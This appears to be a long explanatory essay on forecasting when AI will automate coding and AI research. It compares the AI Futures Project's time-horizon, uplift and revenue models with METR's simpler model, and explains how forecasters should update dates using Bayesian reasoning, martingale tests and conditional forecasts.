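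The table applies these three shapes to the April model's starting point, which is a 15-minute horizon in March 2025 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. It leaves out AI's help with research and the adjustments for cost and speed.

| Horizon required | Years if each doubling takes 10% less time | Years if all take the same time | Years if each takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
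| 10 working years | 3.1 | 6.1 | 14.0 |
| 125 working years | 3.3 | 7.5 | 21.3 |

Raising the requirement from six weeks to 125 years adds 3.7 years to the wait if the doubling time is constant, but only about ten months if each doubling is shorter than the last. The shrinking doubling times, 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 and so on, add up to 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, and any finite requirement is met before then. For a forecaster who is sure of superexponential growth, the horizon an Automated Coder requires therefore has little effect on the forecast date.

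This choice accounts for the swing from 2028 to 2049 that METR's Thomas Kwa found in the full model. That model counts the effective compute needed for each doubling, so a slow horizon trend causes an especially long delay, because it pushes the last doublings into years when computing power and staff are growing more slowly.

The argument for superexponential growth depends on what a horizon means. If a one-month horizon means that a company should hire a person for coding tasks much longer than a month and use AI for shorter ones, then an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Kokotajlo expects such an AI to exist eventually. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so if he is right, the trend must at some point bend upwards or jump.

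He also has a toy model of how this could happen. Suppose an AI starts a task 10 units of progress ahead of a person, but the person then works one unit an hour faster. The person catches up after 10 hours, so the AI's horizon is 10 hours. If better training halves the person's hourly advantage, the horizon becomes 20 hours. If the same amount of training then removes the rest of the advantage, the person never catches up. Steady progress in the AI's ability to keep working has then made its horizon infinite.

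Several readers disagreed with the AI Futures Project's December post. A physicist argued that a finite machine must have a finite horizon, and that an AI doesn't need an infinite one to replace programmers. A software engineer might spend ten years of a career writing software, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks is already superhuman. Chess programs overtook people long ago, though they can't solve infinitely hard puzzles. The physicist also doubted the toy model's straight lines, because extra computing time usually brings AI diminishing gains and eventually none. Another reader offered Moore's law as a counterexample. Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, yet transistor counts still grew only exponentially.

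I think the physicist is right that superhuman coding doesn't require an infinite horizon, but accepting this changes the date less than it might seem. Someone who rejects superexponential growth for that reason should also lower the 125-year requirement. The physicist suggested that even one month at 80% reliability might be enough. If the horizon doubles every four months, lowering the target from 125 years to one month brings the date forward by about three and a half years, which offsets much of the delay from using an exponential. Both parameters depend on the same belief about what long tasks demand, so changing only one can produce a combination of assumptions that nobody holds.

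### Two more anchors: coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. Its forecasters said they did this because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and because people disagree strongly about superexponential growth.

The forecasters prefer to replace the time horizon with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus 1. They are much less uncertain about the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder than about the corresponding time horizon, and they expect the gain to grow almost exponentially until that milestone is near. But uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon.

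The full model uses a curve that relates effective compute to the share of coding tasks AI can do. Today's uplift fixes one point on the curve. The horizon and revenue methods extrapolate a trend to set the effective compute at which AI can do all the tasks. In the uplift method, the forecaster enters how fast uplift is growing now, and the fitted curve gives the effective compute needed for the Automated Coder.

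The revenue method relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many tests. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index rises 15 points a year in the model, which implies about tenfold revenue growth a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow, so their median estimates of the current rate are five- to sevenfold a year. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. If that were 100 times today's revenue, reaching it would take 2 years at tenfold annual growth and 2.9 years at fivefold.

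That guess is hard to defend. In December 2025 the same group declined to build its model on revenue, partly because it was unclear what level of revenue would correspond to artificial general intelligence. No obvious level corresponds to the Automated Coder either. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers, and neither is a good indicator of whether its AI can replace programmers.

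Each forecaster runs the three methods separately and combines the results in a weighted mixture, giving uplift the most weight. For example, if the weights were 50% for uplift, 30% for horizon and 20% for revenue, and the methods gave a 60%, 50% and 30% chance, respectively, of an Automated Coder by some year, the overall chance would be 30 + 15 + 6, or 51%.

All three methods produced similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. He had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied. The forecasters acknowledge they may still have favoured values that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen results from a simple uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters. The methods also share forecasts of computing power and staff, so an error in those forecasts would move all three dates together. The agreement between the methods is therefore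 better evidence that Kokotajlo's beliefs are consistent than that the date is right.

### The three-parameter uplift model

The AI Futures Project also published a version of the uplift method that anyone can work by hand, and reported that it gives similar results to the full one. It needs today's uplift U₀, the uplift at the Automated Coder U₁, and the time D in which the gain doubles. The wait is

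T = D · log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the gain (the uplift minus 1). The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, this gives an arrival date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

| Change | Doublings | Months | Date |
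|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 8.89 | 44 | April 2030 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| The Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

Of these changes, the one to today's uplift has the largest effect, adding almost two years. The value of 1.04 is the low end of the 1.04 to 1.2 range found in a METR study. Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound, because METR believes that programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff, however, reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Using that value would bring the date forward to September 2027.

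Small errors in measuring uplift have large effects when uplift is low. Mistaking 1.04 for 1.08 shifts the forecast date by five months, because the gain doubles, while mistaking 2.00 for 2.04 shifts it by about nine days. The choice of target matters much less. The full model's median is 32, but Kokotajlo uses 20 because a company could replace its programmers with AIs that do the work less efficiently.

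The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so an error in the doubling time can matter just as much. If it were ten months instead of five, the Automated Coder would arrive 42 months after August 2026 instead of 21. The evidence for a short doubling time comes mainly from two surveys of Anthropic staff. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus one) grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The model in the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

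The surveys are weak evidence for a growth rate. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a separate survey. Kokotajlo accepts that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the bias has been growing. That holds if they always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion. If the true gains were half the reported ones, for example, they would still have grown twelvefold, but other kinds of constant bias would change the doubling time.

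One reader of the August post raised the more basic objection that an AI could make programmers 20 times faster and still be useless without them, if there is some part of the job it can't do at all. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows a curve that levels off above 100%, at 105% by default, so AI will be able to do every task once it is capable enough. The forecasters defend this assumption by arguing that it's unrealistic for some coding tasks to remain beyond AI forever. Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland for the August forecasts, worries instead that the trend could slow. If AIs' judgement and trustworthiness improve more slowly than their technical skill, judgement and trustworthiness could become the limit on how much AIs speed people up.

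### METR's simpler model

Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. Kwa built it in about 15 hours. It does not include a time horizon, and it treats coding and research taste as a single skill. Its median date for the automation of 99% of AI research and development is in 2032.

Two equations do most of the work. In the first, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, C is computing power and S is software efficiency, so C · S is effective compute:

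f / (1 − f) = (C · S / E)ᵛ

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation follows from better AI. (Kwa writes the same relation as an S-shaped curve.) The second equation gives the growth of software efficiency:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers. They work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

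The first equation alone gives a rough date. Kwa put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. The midpoints are 37.5% and 2.85. Raising f from 37.5% to 99% raises f / (1 − f) from 0.6 to 99, or 165-fold, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 165^2.85, about two million. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, this takes 5.7 years, until September 2031. The full simulation, in which growth in computing power slows after 2029, gives a somewhat later date.

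Kwa found that v and β affected the date most. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the date moved only to 2034. He concluded that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance of one or the other can't be more than 70% confident in a date before 2036, however closely the models agree.

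Much of the gap between the 2032 date and Kokotajlo's 2028 comes from the choice of milestone. In Kwa's model, uplift is 1 / (1 − f), so 99% automation means an uplift of 100, whereas Kokotajlo's Automated Coder milestone requires an uplift of only 20. Uplift minus 1 equals f / (1 − f), the left side of Kwa's first equation, so his model is the three-parameter uplift model in different notation as long as effective compute grows at a steady rate.

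At Kwa's midpoints, uplift reaches about 2 in August 2026, the same as Kokotajlo's estimate, and the gain doubles about every nine months. Replacing Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time with nine months in the three-parameter formula moves the date for an uplift of 20 from May 2028 to late 2029. Five months is at the fast end of Kwa's range of about 5 to 14 months. Some difference is expected because Kwa's uplift covers all AI research and Kokotajlo's covers only coding. Measuring uplift repeatedly would do more to settle the disagreement than arguing further about 125-year tasks.

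### Detail or simplicity

The argument for using 33 parameters is that at least that many factors matter in the real world. With a detailed model, someone who expects a chip shortage can change the forecast of computing power without changing anything else. The AI Futures Project also wants to estimate what would happen if governments restricted computing power, and how quickly superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder. Kwa's model can't be used for the second estimate because it doesn't treat research taste separately. Kwa himself calls the more detailed approach admirable and somewhat necessary.

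He prefers a simple model because a complex one can be harder to understand, more sensitive to its assumptions and more likely to fit noise. For example, he thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the value of the parameter for horizon growth. A reader can check an eight-parameter model in an afternoon and see which guess is responsible for the result.

Kwa's simple model still relies on guesswork. He took his parameter values from other AI timeline models and from asking around, so his results are not independent of the AI Futures Project's. He wanted to test the model on pre-2026 data but thought this probably wasn't feasible because AI automated so little research before 2025.

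The simple models seem good enough for dating the Automated Coder alone, as long as computing power keeps growing at about its present rate. The extra detail becomes more valuable for later dates. In Kwa's inputs, growth in computing power falls from 2.6-fold a year to 2-fold in 2030 and continues to slow, and the number of researchers stops doubling every year after 2029. A three-parameter extrapolation that runs past 2029 misses both changes, so it will tend to give dates that are too early unless AI's help with research makes up the difference.

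## How far should one observation move the date?

Two modellers who see the same slow year can end up with dates more than three years apart if one attributes it to chance and the other concludes that the true growth rate is lower. Most observations justify a revision between these two. Modellers can calculate its size with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, provided they have stated how uncertain the old rate and the new measurement are.

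### Updating a growth rate

Suppose the modeller in the 1,000-fold example starts in 2026 with an estimated growth rate of 1.1 e-folds a year and a standard deviation of 0.3. That means there is about a two-thirds chance that the true rate is between 0.8 and 1.4. Over the next two years, the logical-qubit count grows at only 0.8 e-folds a year. Because progress is uneven, a two-year average can differ from the underlying rate, and the modeller gives that error a standard deviation of 0.3 too.

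If both uncertainties follow bell curves, the new rate is a weighted average of the old rate and the observed one. The weight on the observation is

w = s₀² / (s₀² + s²)

where s₀ is the standard deviation of the old rate and s is that of the observation's error. Both are 0.3 here, so w is one half and the new rate is 0.95. The count has covered 1.6 of the 6.9 e-folds it needs. The other 5.3 will take 5.6 years at the new rate, which moves the crossover date from 2032.3 to 2033.6.

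The slip of 1.3 years has two parts. By 2028 the count should have grown by 2.2 e-folds, but it is 0.6 behind, which would take about half a year to make up at the old rate. This delay is the same whatever the modeller believes about the future. The remaining three quarters of a year come from expecting slower growth from now on, and they depend on the weight.

| Error in the two-year average | Weight on the observation | New rate | Crossover |
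|---|---|---|---|
| So large that the modeller ignores it | 0% | 1.10 | 2032.8 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 1.04 | 2033.1 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.95 | 2033.6 |
| 0.15 | 80% | 0.86 | 2034.2 |
| None | 100% | 0.80 | 2034.6 |

The table assumes that the count is exact. If growth was perfectly steady and the shortfall came from measurement error, the true count fell less far behind than it appeared to. The best estimate of the growth rate would then be 0.95 for the whole period since 2026, and the crossover would be 2033.3. Measurement error matters more for AI time horizons, which METR has to estimate from a sample of tasks, than for a count of qubits.

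An observation can also make the date more certain without moving it. If the count had grown at exactly 1.1 a year, the crossover would have stayed at 2032.3, but the modeller would have become surer of the rate. Assuming steady growth afterwards, the two-thirds range for the date would have narrowed from 2030.9–2034.6 to 2031.6–2033.3.

The modeller can use the same two standard deviations to judge how surprising the result is. Before the measurement, the two-year average had a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42, so a result of 0.8 or lower had about a one-in-four chance and is no reason to doubt the model. A result of no growth would have had about a one-in-200 chance, and a modeller who saw it should question the assumptions before recalculating the rate.

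Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Someone who follows quantum computing through company announcements and updates by instinct is therefore likely to move the date too often, because the announcements are a steady stream of weak evidence.

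### When nothing happens

The absence of the event is also evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a CRQC will arrive within ten years, spread evenly at two percentage points a year. If five years pass without one, ten of the original 100 points are ruled out. Ten of the remaining 90 fall in the next five years, so the chance of arrival in that period is now 10/90, or about 11%.

The chance of arrival in the next year has meanwhile risen slightly, from 2% to 2/90, or 2.2%. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) point out how counterintuitive this is in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. It is like searching a desk for a letter that may be in one of its ten drawers. With each empty drawer, the next one becomes more likely to hold the letter, while the chance that the letter is in the desk at all goes down.

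A searcher's initial beliefs determine whether waiting should make them more or less hopeful overall. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) contrasts two economic models of research. In the standard model, a project is either good or worthless, and each failure raises the probability that it is worthless. In the other, failures make the researcher more optimistic about the projects still untried, so they never willingly give up a search under way.

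The effect on a median date also depends on the starting belief. If a forecast gave an event a p% chance of happening by some date, and that date passes without it, the new median is the old forecast's (50 + p/2)th percentile. In December 2025, Lifland's personal forecast gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027. If mid-2027 passed without one and he learned nothing else, his new median would be his old 55th percentile.

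One case is especially simple. The hazard, h, is the rate at which an event arrives given that it hasn't happened yet. If h is constant, the chance of getting through t years without the event is e^(−ht). For someone who has already waited t years, the chance of waiting at least s more is

e^(−h(t + s)) / e^(−ht) = e^(−hs)

With a constant hazard h, the median remaining wait is always ln(2)/h, however many years have already passed. At a hazard of 7% a year, that is 9.9 years, whether the forecaster calculates it in 2026 or in 2031, so the median date moves five years later over that period. Forecasters can therefore keep saying that a technology is ten years away without having updated wrongly.

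The table compares this with two other beliefs, counting years from the first forecast.

| Belief at the start | First median | Median after five years without arrival | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve centred on year 7, standard deviation 3 years | 7.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Constant hazard of 7% a year | 9.9 | 14.9 | 5.0 |
| Hazard of either 20% or 2% a year, equally likely | 9.0 | 23.3 | 14.3 |

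In the last row, the forecaster doesn't know whether the field is close to success or far from it. After five years without success, the chance that it was close falls from 50% to 29%, and the median date moves later by far more than five years.

If a model gave an event no chance of happening yet, the fact that it hasn't happened doesn't change the forecast. In Grover and colleagues' hardware-only simulation, the earliest possible date for breaking RSA-2048 is 2030.7. Until then, only measurements of progress can change that forecast, so it matters that the model specifies some.

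### Revisions should not be predictable

If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance today and knows they will give it 50% next year, 30% is too low. A rational forecaster's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes people who become much more worried about AI whenever an impressive new model comes out. That makes sense if the model was better than they expected. If they had already expected it to be that good, they should have been worried beforehand.

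A parameterised model can contain the same mistake. The published logical-qubit requirement for breaking RSA-2048 fell from about 6,200 to about 1,400 in six years, or about 0.25 e-folds a year. A modeller who expects this decline to continue, but keeps today's target fixed, can foresee that later estimates will bring the date forward. Adding 0.25 to the growth rate of 1.1 would include the expected decline now, moving the crossover from 2032.3 to 2031.1. A modeller who thinks researchers have already found the easy savings has no reason to make this change.

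Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the martingale property into a test that can be applied without knowing what the right forecast was. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. For a rational forecaster, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty.

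To prove this, let p be today's probability and q the next one, so that the average of q is p. The average of (q − p)² is then the average of q² minus p². Uncertainty is p − p² today and q − q² after the update. Since q averages p, the average fall in uncertainty is also the average of q² minus p².

Their example is the chance that two coin tosses will both give heads. It starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0% and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

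Suppose a forecaster moves the chance of a CRQC by 2035 from 30% to 50% and back, twice. The movement is 4 × 0.2², or 0.16, and the uncertainty is the same as at the start. This proves little about one forecaster. For a forecast that starts at 50% and runs until the outcome is known, Augenblick and Rabin estimate that a rational forecaster has at most about a 5% chance of exceeding a movement of 1.3, whatever form the evidence takes. Exceeding 1.3 would take 33 revisions of 20 points each. In their simulation of a regular stream of noisy signals, the chance of exceeding it was 0.2%.

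A run of revisions in one direction is even weaker evidence of irrationality. If the 20% forecast is spread evenly over ten years, the probability falls to 18.4% after one uneventful year, 16.7% after two, and zero after ten. There is an 80% chance that all ten revisions will be downward. The forecaster is still rational, because each year also carries a small chance of a jump to 100%. The expected probability after the first year is therefore still 20% (2% × 100% + 98% × 18.4%). Augenblick and Rabin show that no single sequence of very small moves can count against rationality, using the example of a politician whose chances rise slightly with each day that passes without a gaffe.

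This partly answers the complaint, discussed in the forum post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, that people whose views drift one way for years should notice the trend and jump to the end of it. They should do so if they can predict the average of their future views, but not if the drift only reflects the most likely outcome.

Published dates are harder to test than probabilities. The martingale property applies to the mean date, but most timelines report a median, which can move later in most years even when the forecaster is rational. Augenblick and Rabin also prove that any sequence of mean values, however erratic, could be likely for some rational forecaster. A tester therefore needs to know how uncertain the forecaster is. If the standard deviation is three years, the squares of all later revisions to the mean should add up to nine on average by the time the event arrives.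 One three-year revision or nine one-year revisions would give that total.

The test is most useful on large collections of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Movement in prices on a sports-betting exchange was close to the rational benchmark. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) found movement of more than five times the benchmark in a survey of what people expected to earn. Timeline forecasters have not yet produced enough resolved forecasts for a comparable test, and Sarma and colleagues note a similar lack in AI generally.

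Comparing forecasters with one another can't replace that test. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave small open language models 1,613 pairs of forecasting questions and news items. The models changed their probabilities far less than the human crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did, but this comparison doesn't show whether the crowd moved by the right amount.

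### Counting the same evidence twice

A single result often seems relevant to several parameters. Suppose logical qubits grow at 1.43 e-folds a year instead of 1.1, and the modeller thinks AI tools helped. The observation fits either a baseline rate of 1.1 with an acceleration factor of 1.3 or a baseline of 1.43 with no acceleration. Both put the crossover in the original 1,000-fold example at 2030.8. If the modeller raises the baseline to 1.43 and also applies the factor of 1.3, the date becomes 2029.7, more than a year earlier, with no evidence for the difference.

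The AI Futures Project made a version of this mistake when it double counted AI's help. The mistake is easy to make in any model that multiplies two parameters together, because data on their product can't show how much each one contributed.

A modeller can also count the same evidence twice when it arrives by two routes. Suppose the modeller in the first example reads about the two slow years in a company report, then again in a survey whose respondents had read that report. Treating these as separate observations would lower the rate to 0.90 instead of 0.95 and move the crossover to 2033.9. It would also make the modeller too confident, because the rate's standard deviation would be 0.17 when it should be 0.21.

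Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier AGI dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they call independent methods. But if survey respondents, traders and modellers were all reacting to the same few AI systems and benchmark results, their agreement adds little evidence beyond those results.

### When the curve has the wrong shape

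The calculations so far assume that a constant rate is the right description and that only its value is in doubt. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, developed a way to update a model's parameters while admitting that the model itself is imperfect. It treats each observation as a sum:

observation = model output + discrepancy + measurement error

Model discrepancy is the gap between a model and reality that remains even with the best parameter values. Leaving it out of the analysis does more harm as data accumulate. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) gives the example of a machine that would turn effort into work at a rate of 0.65 without friction. Friction takes a growing share as effort rises, but the analyst fits a straight line. With 11 observations, the estimated rate is 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91, the estimate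 is 0.571 and the standard deviation is 0.012, which puts the true value more than six standard deviations away. Further data would only make the analyst more confident in a value near 0.565.

Errors are largest in forecasts beyond the range of the data. Those observations covered efforts up to 4. At an effort of 20, the fitted line predicts about 11.3 units of work, while the formula for the real machine gives 6.5. A timeline is always a forecast of this kind, since nobody has data from near the crossover.

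IBM's roadmap shows how the problem could arise with qubits, because its planned growth is steep at first and then slows. Suppose the company reaches its target of about 200 logical qubits on schedule in 2029. A modeller who fits a constant rate to the first three years gets 1.77 e-folds a year. With a required factor of 1,000, that rate moves the crossover to 2029.9. On IBM's own plan it would be about 2031.8, so the modeller has moved the date nearly two years too far despite using accurate data.

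One defence is to treat the possible bend in the curve as extra error. In the example of two years at 0.8, if the modeller thinks the later rate could differ from the early one by another 0.3, the observation's total error rises from 0.3 to 0.42, its weight falls from a half to a third, and the new crossover is 2033.3 instead of 2033.6. Even a perfect measurement of the early years would then have a weight of at most a half, because the bend would still be unknown.

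The size of that allowance has to come from outside the data, because observations alone can't separate a parameter's value from the model's discrepancy. As O'Hagan explains, for any parameter value, some discrepancy makes the model fit reality perfectly. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) found that adding a general-purpose discrepancy term corrected predictions within the range of the data, but they recovered the true parameter only by adding realistic prior beliefs about the discrepancy. In their machine example, it helped to specify that friction is negligible at low effort and then grows.

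A timeline modeller can do something similar by stating whether growth is likely to slow and why. Lifland placed his own forecast about a year and a half after his model's median, partly to allow for a possible slowdown outside the model itself.

### Committing to an update in advance

The more measurements a field has, the easier it is to find one that seems to justify moving a date. Suppose ten independent indicators each have a one-in-four chance of a clear shortfall, as the qubit count did in the first example. The chance that at least one falls short is 94%. A forecaster who waits for the results before choosing which indicator counts as a milestone can therefore nearly always justify a later date, and can justify an earlier one in the same way.

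Conditional forecasts prevent this if the forecaster writes them down before the result. A conditional forecast gives one probability for the main event if some earlier event happens, and another if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that a company will demonstrate 100 logical qubits by the end of 2028, and puts the chance of a CRQC by 2035 at 60% if that happens and 20% if it doesn't. Today's forecast for a CRQC by 2035 must then be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20%, or 36%. If the forecaster gives any other figure, at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

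A parameterised model can produce conditional dates automatically. In 2026, the modeller in the first example could have published this table for use in 2028.

| Growth in the qubit count, 2026 to 2028 | New rate | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 0.80 | 2035.4 |
| 5-fold | 0.95 | 2033.6 |
| 9-fold | 1.10 | 2032.3 |
| 16-fold | 1.25 | 2031.3 |
| 30-fold | 1.40 | 2030.5 |

This is a full update rule because readers can object to it before anyone knows which row will apply, and can check afterwards whether the modeller followed it. The rate is a divisor, so bad news moves the date further than equally surprising good news.

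The modeller still has to choose which events to include. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) developed a method for this called conditional trees. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) about earlier events that would change their minds. The interviews yielded 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how each answer would change their view of the extinction risk.

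McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which is the expected size of the update. An event that would change the forecast a lot but almost certainly won't happen scores low, as does a likely event that would change it little. They also expressed the score as a share of the maximum, which is roughly the fraction of today's uncertainty that the answer should remove. If we measure uncertainty with Augenblick and Rabin's p(1 − p), the answer to the 100-qubit question above should remove about 17% of it.

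The best question in the trial, about AI causing deaths on a large scale followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.3%. The best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites scored 0.28%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. However, this result rests on the judgements of eight people, who were guessing how they would react, sometimes in under a minute.

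A milestone that would convince one person may mean little to another. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, FRI reports that people worried about AI mostly chose questions about whether researchers can make AI systems behave as intended, while sceptics mostly chose questions about lethal technologies and demonstrated harm. A modeller working alone is therefore likely to pick milestones that would persuade people who share the model's assumptions.

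Metaculus has hosted the main extinction question since August 2024, along with four of the most informative earlier questions and a conditional forecast for each. McCaslin and colleagues propose waiting until the first questions resolve in 2030, then checking whether the forecasters change their minds as much as they expected to.

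## What has moved the published AI dates?

The AI Futures Project published its first model in April 2025 and has revised its forecasts four times since, in December 2025 and in April, August and November 2026. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier.

A forecaster can change a date because of new data, a change in how the data are measured, a revised forecasting model, or a new judgement about an input that nobody can measure. Sometimes the question changes, so the old and new dates refer to different events. Only new data shows that AI has moved faster or slower than expected. A better forecasting model would have improved last year's forecast too, so the shift it causes is not evidence that AI has sped up or slowed down.

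| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, for AGI | 2030, for the superhuman coder |
| December 2025 | late 2029, for the Automated Coder | mid-2032, for the Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | mid-2028, for the Automated Coder | mid-2030, for the Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | end of 2028, for the Superhuman AI Researcher | about 2030, for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
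| November 2026 | 2027, for the Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, for the Superhuman AI Researcher |

A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is a harder target than the Automated Coder because it covers research as well as programming.

### 2025: a new model and later dates

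According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI stayed at 2027 from 2022 until February 2025, when he moved it to 2028. He credited the change to Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps argument, which he said probably convinced him because events such as a slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, had already shaped his intuitions. By August 2025 his median was the end of 2029.

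The *AI 2027* scenario kept its original dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a member of the scenario team explained that 2027 was still the year Kokotajlo considered most likely. Others on the team had median forecasts in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 gave dates three to five years later than its predecessor, mainly because of changes to the model, including better treatment of how software improvements get harder to find. The forecast milestone also changed, from the superhuman coder to the easier Automated Coder, which on its own would have made the dates earlier.

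Lifland's personal forecast moved by only about two and a half years, because he had never fully trusted the old model. The model's preferred method gave December 2028, and he had added more than a year to allow for unknown problems. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had added the extra time.

Newspapers made the change look larger than it was. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the date for AI to code autonomously had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, but this compared the date in the scenario with one from a forecast. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that the group had already expected dates later than 2027 when it published the scenario, and that its forecasts had since moved only slightly later.

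### April 2026: a shorter doubling time

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, and his December date had been slightly later than early 2032.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, for three reasons. METR's new version of its measurements, Time Horizon 1.1, showed faster growth than the old one. The newly tested models Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend. The forecasters had also examined the existing data more closely and changed their judgement. They did not publish how much each reason contributed.

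Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A simple extrapolation shows roughly how much each change mattered. Suppose the best 80% horizon at the time was one hour, and a working year has 2,000 hours.

| Horizon required | Doubling time | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 12.6 | 69 |
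| 3 years | 4 months | 12.6 | 50 |
| 1 year | 4 months | 11.0 | 44 |

The faster doubling time removes 19 months and the lower requirement another 6. The full model is more complicated, and Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half, but the doubling time probably accounts for most of that change.

Opus 4.6 influenced both parameters. Its measured horizon supported the shorter doubling time, and Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because he found the model impressive. Using it for both is reasonable if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its measured horizon suggested. If it was impressive only because it could do longer tasks, he counted the same progress twice.

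The forecasters also gave some weight to less formal evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and some researchers at AI companies were still predicting earlier dates for automated AI research than the forecasters were.

### The yardstick behind the doubling time

METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to an AI's success on tasks of different lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 software tasks. Typically, about four engineers attempt each task, and METR takes the average time of those who succeed as its length. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

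If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, METR's standard curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

The number α reflects how capable the AI is, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

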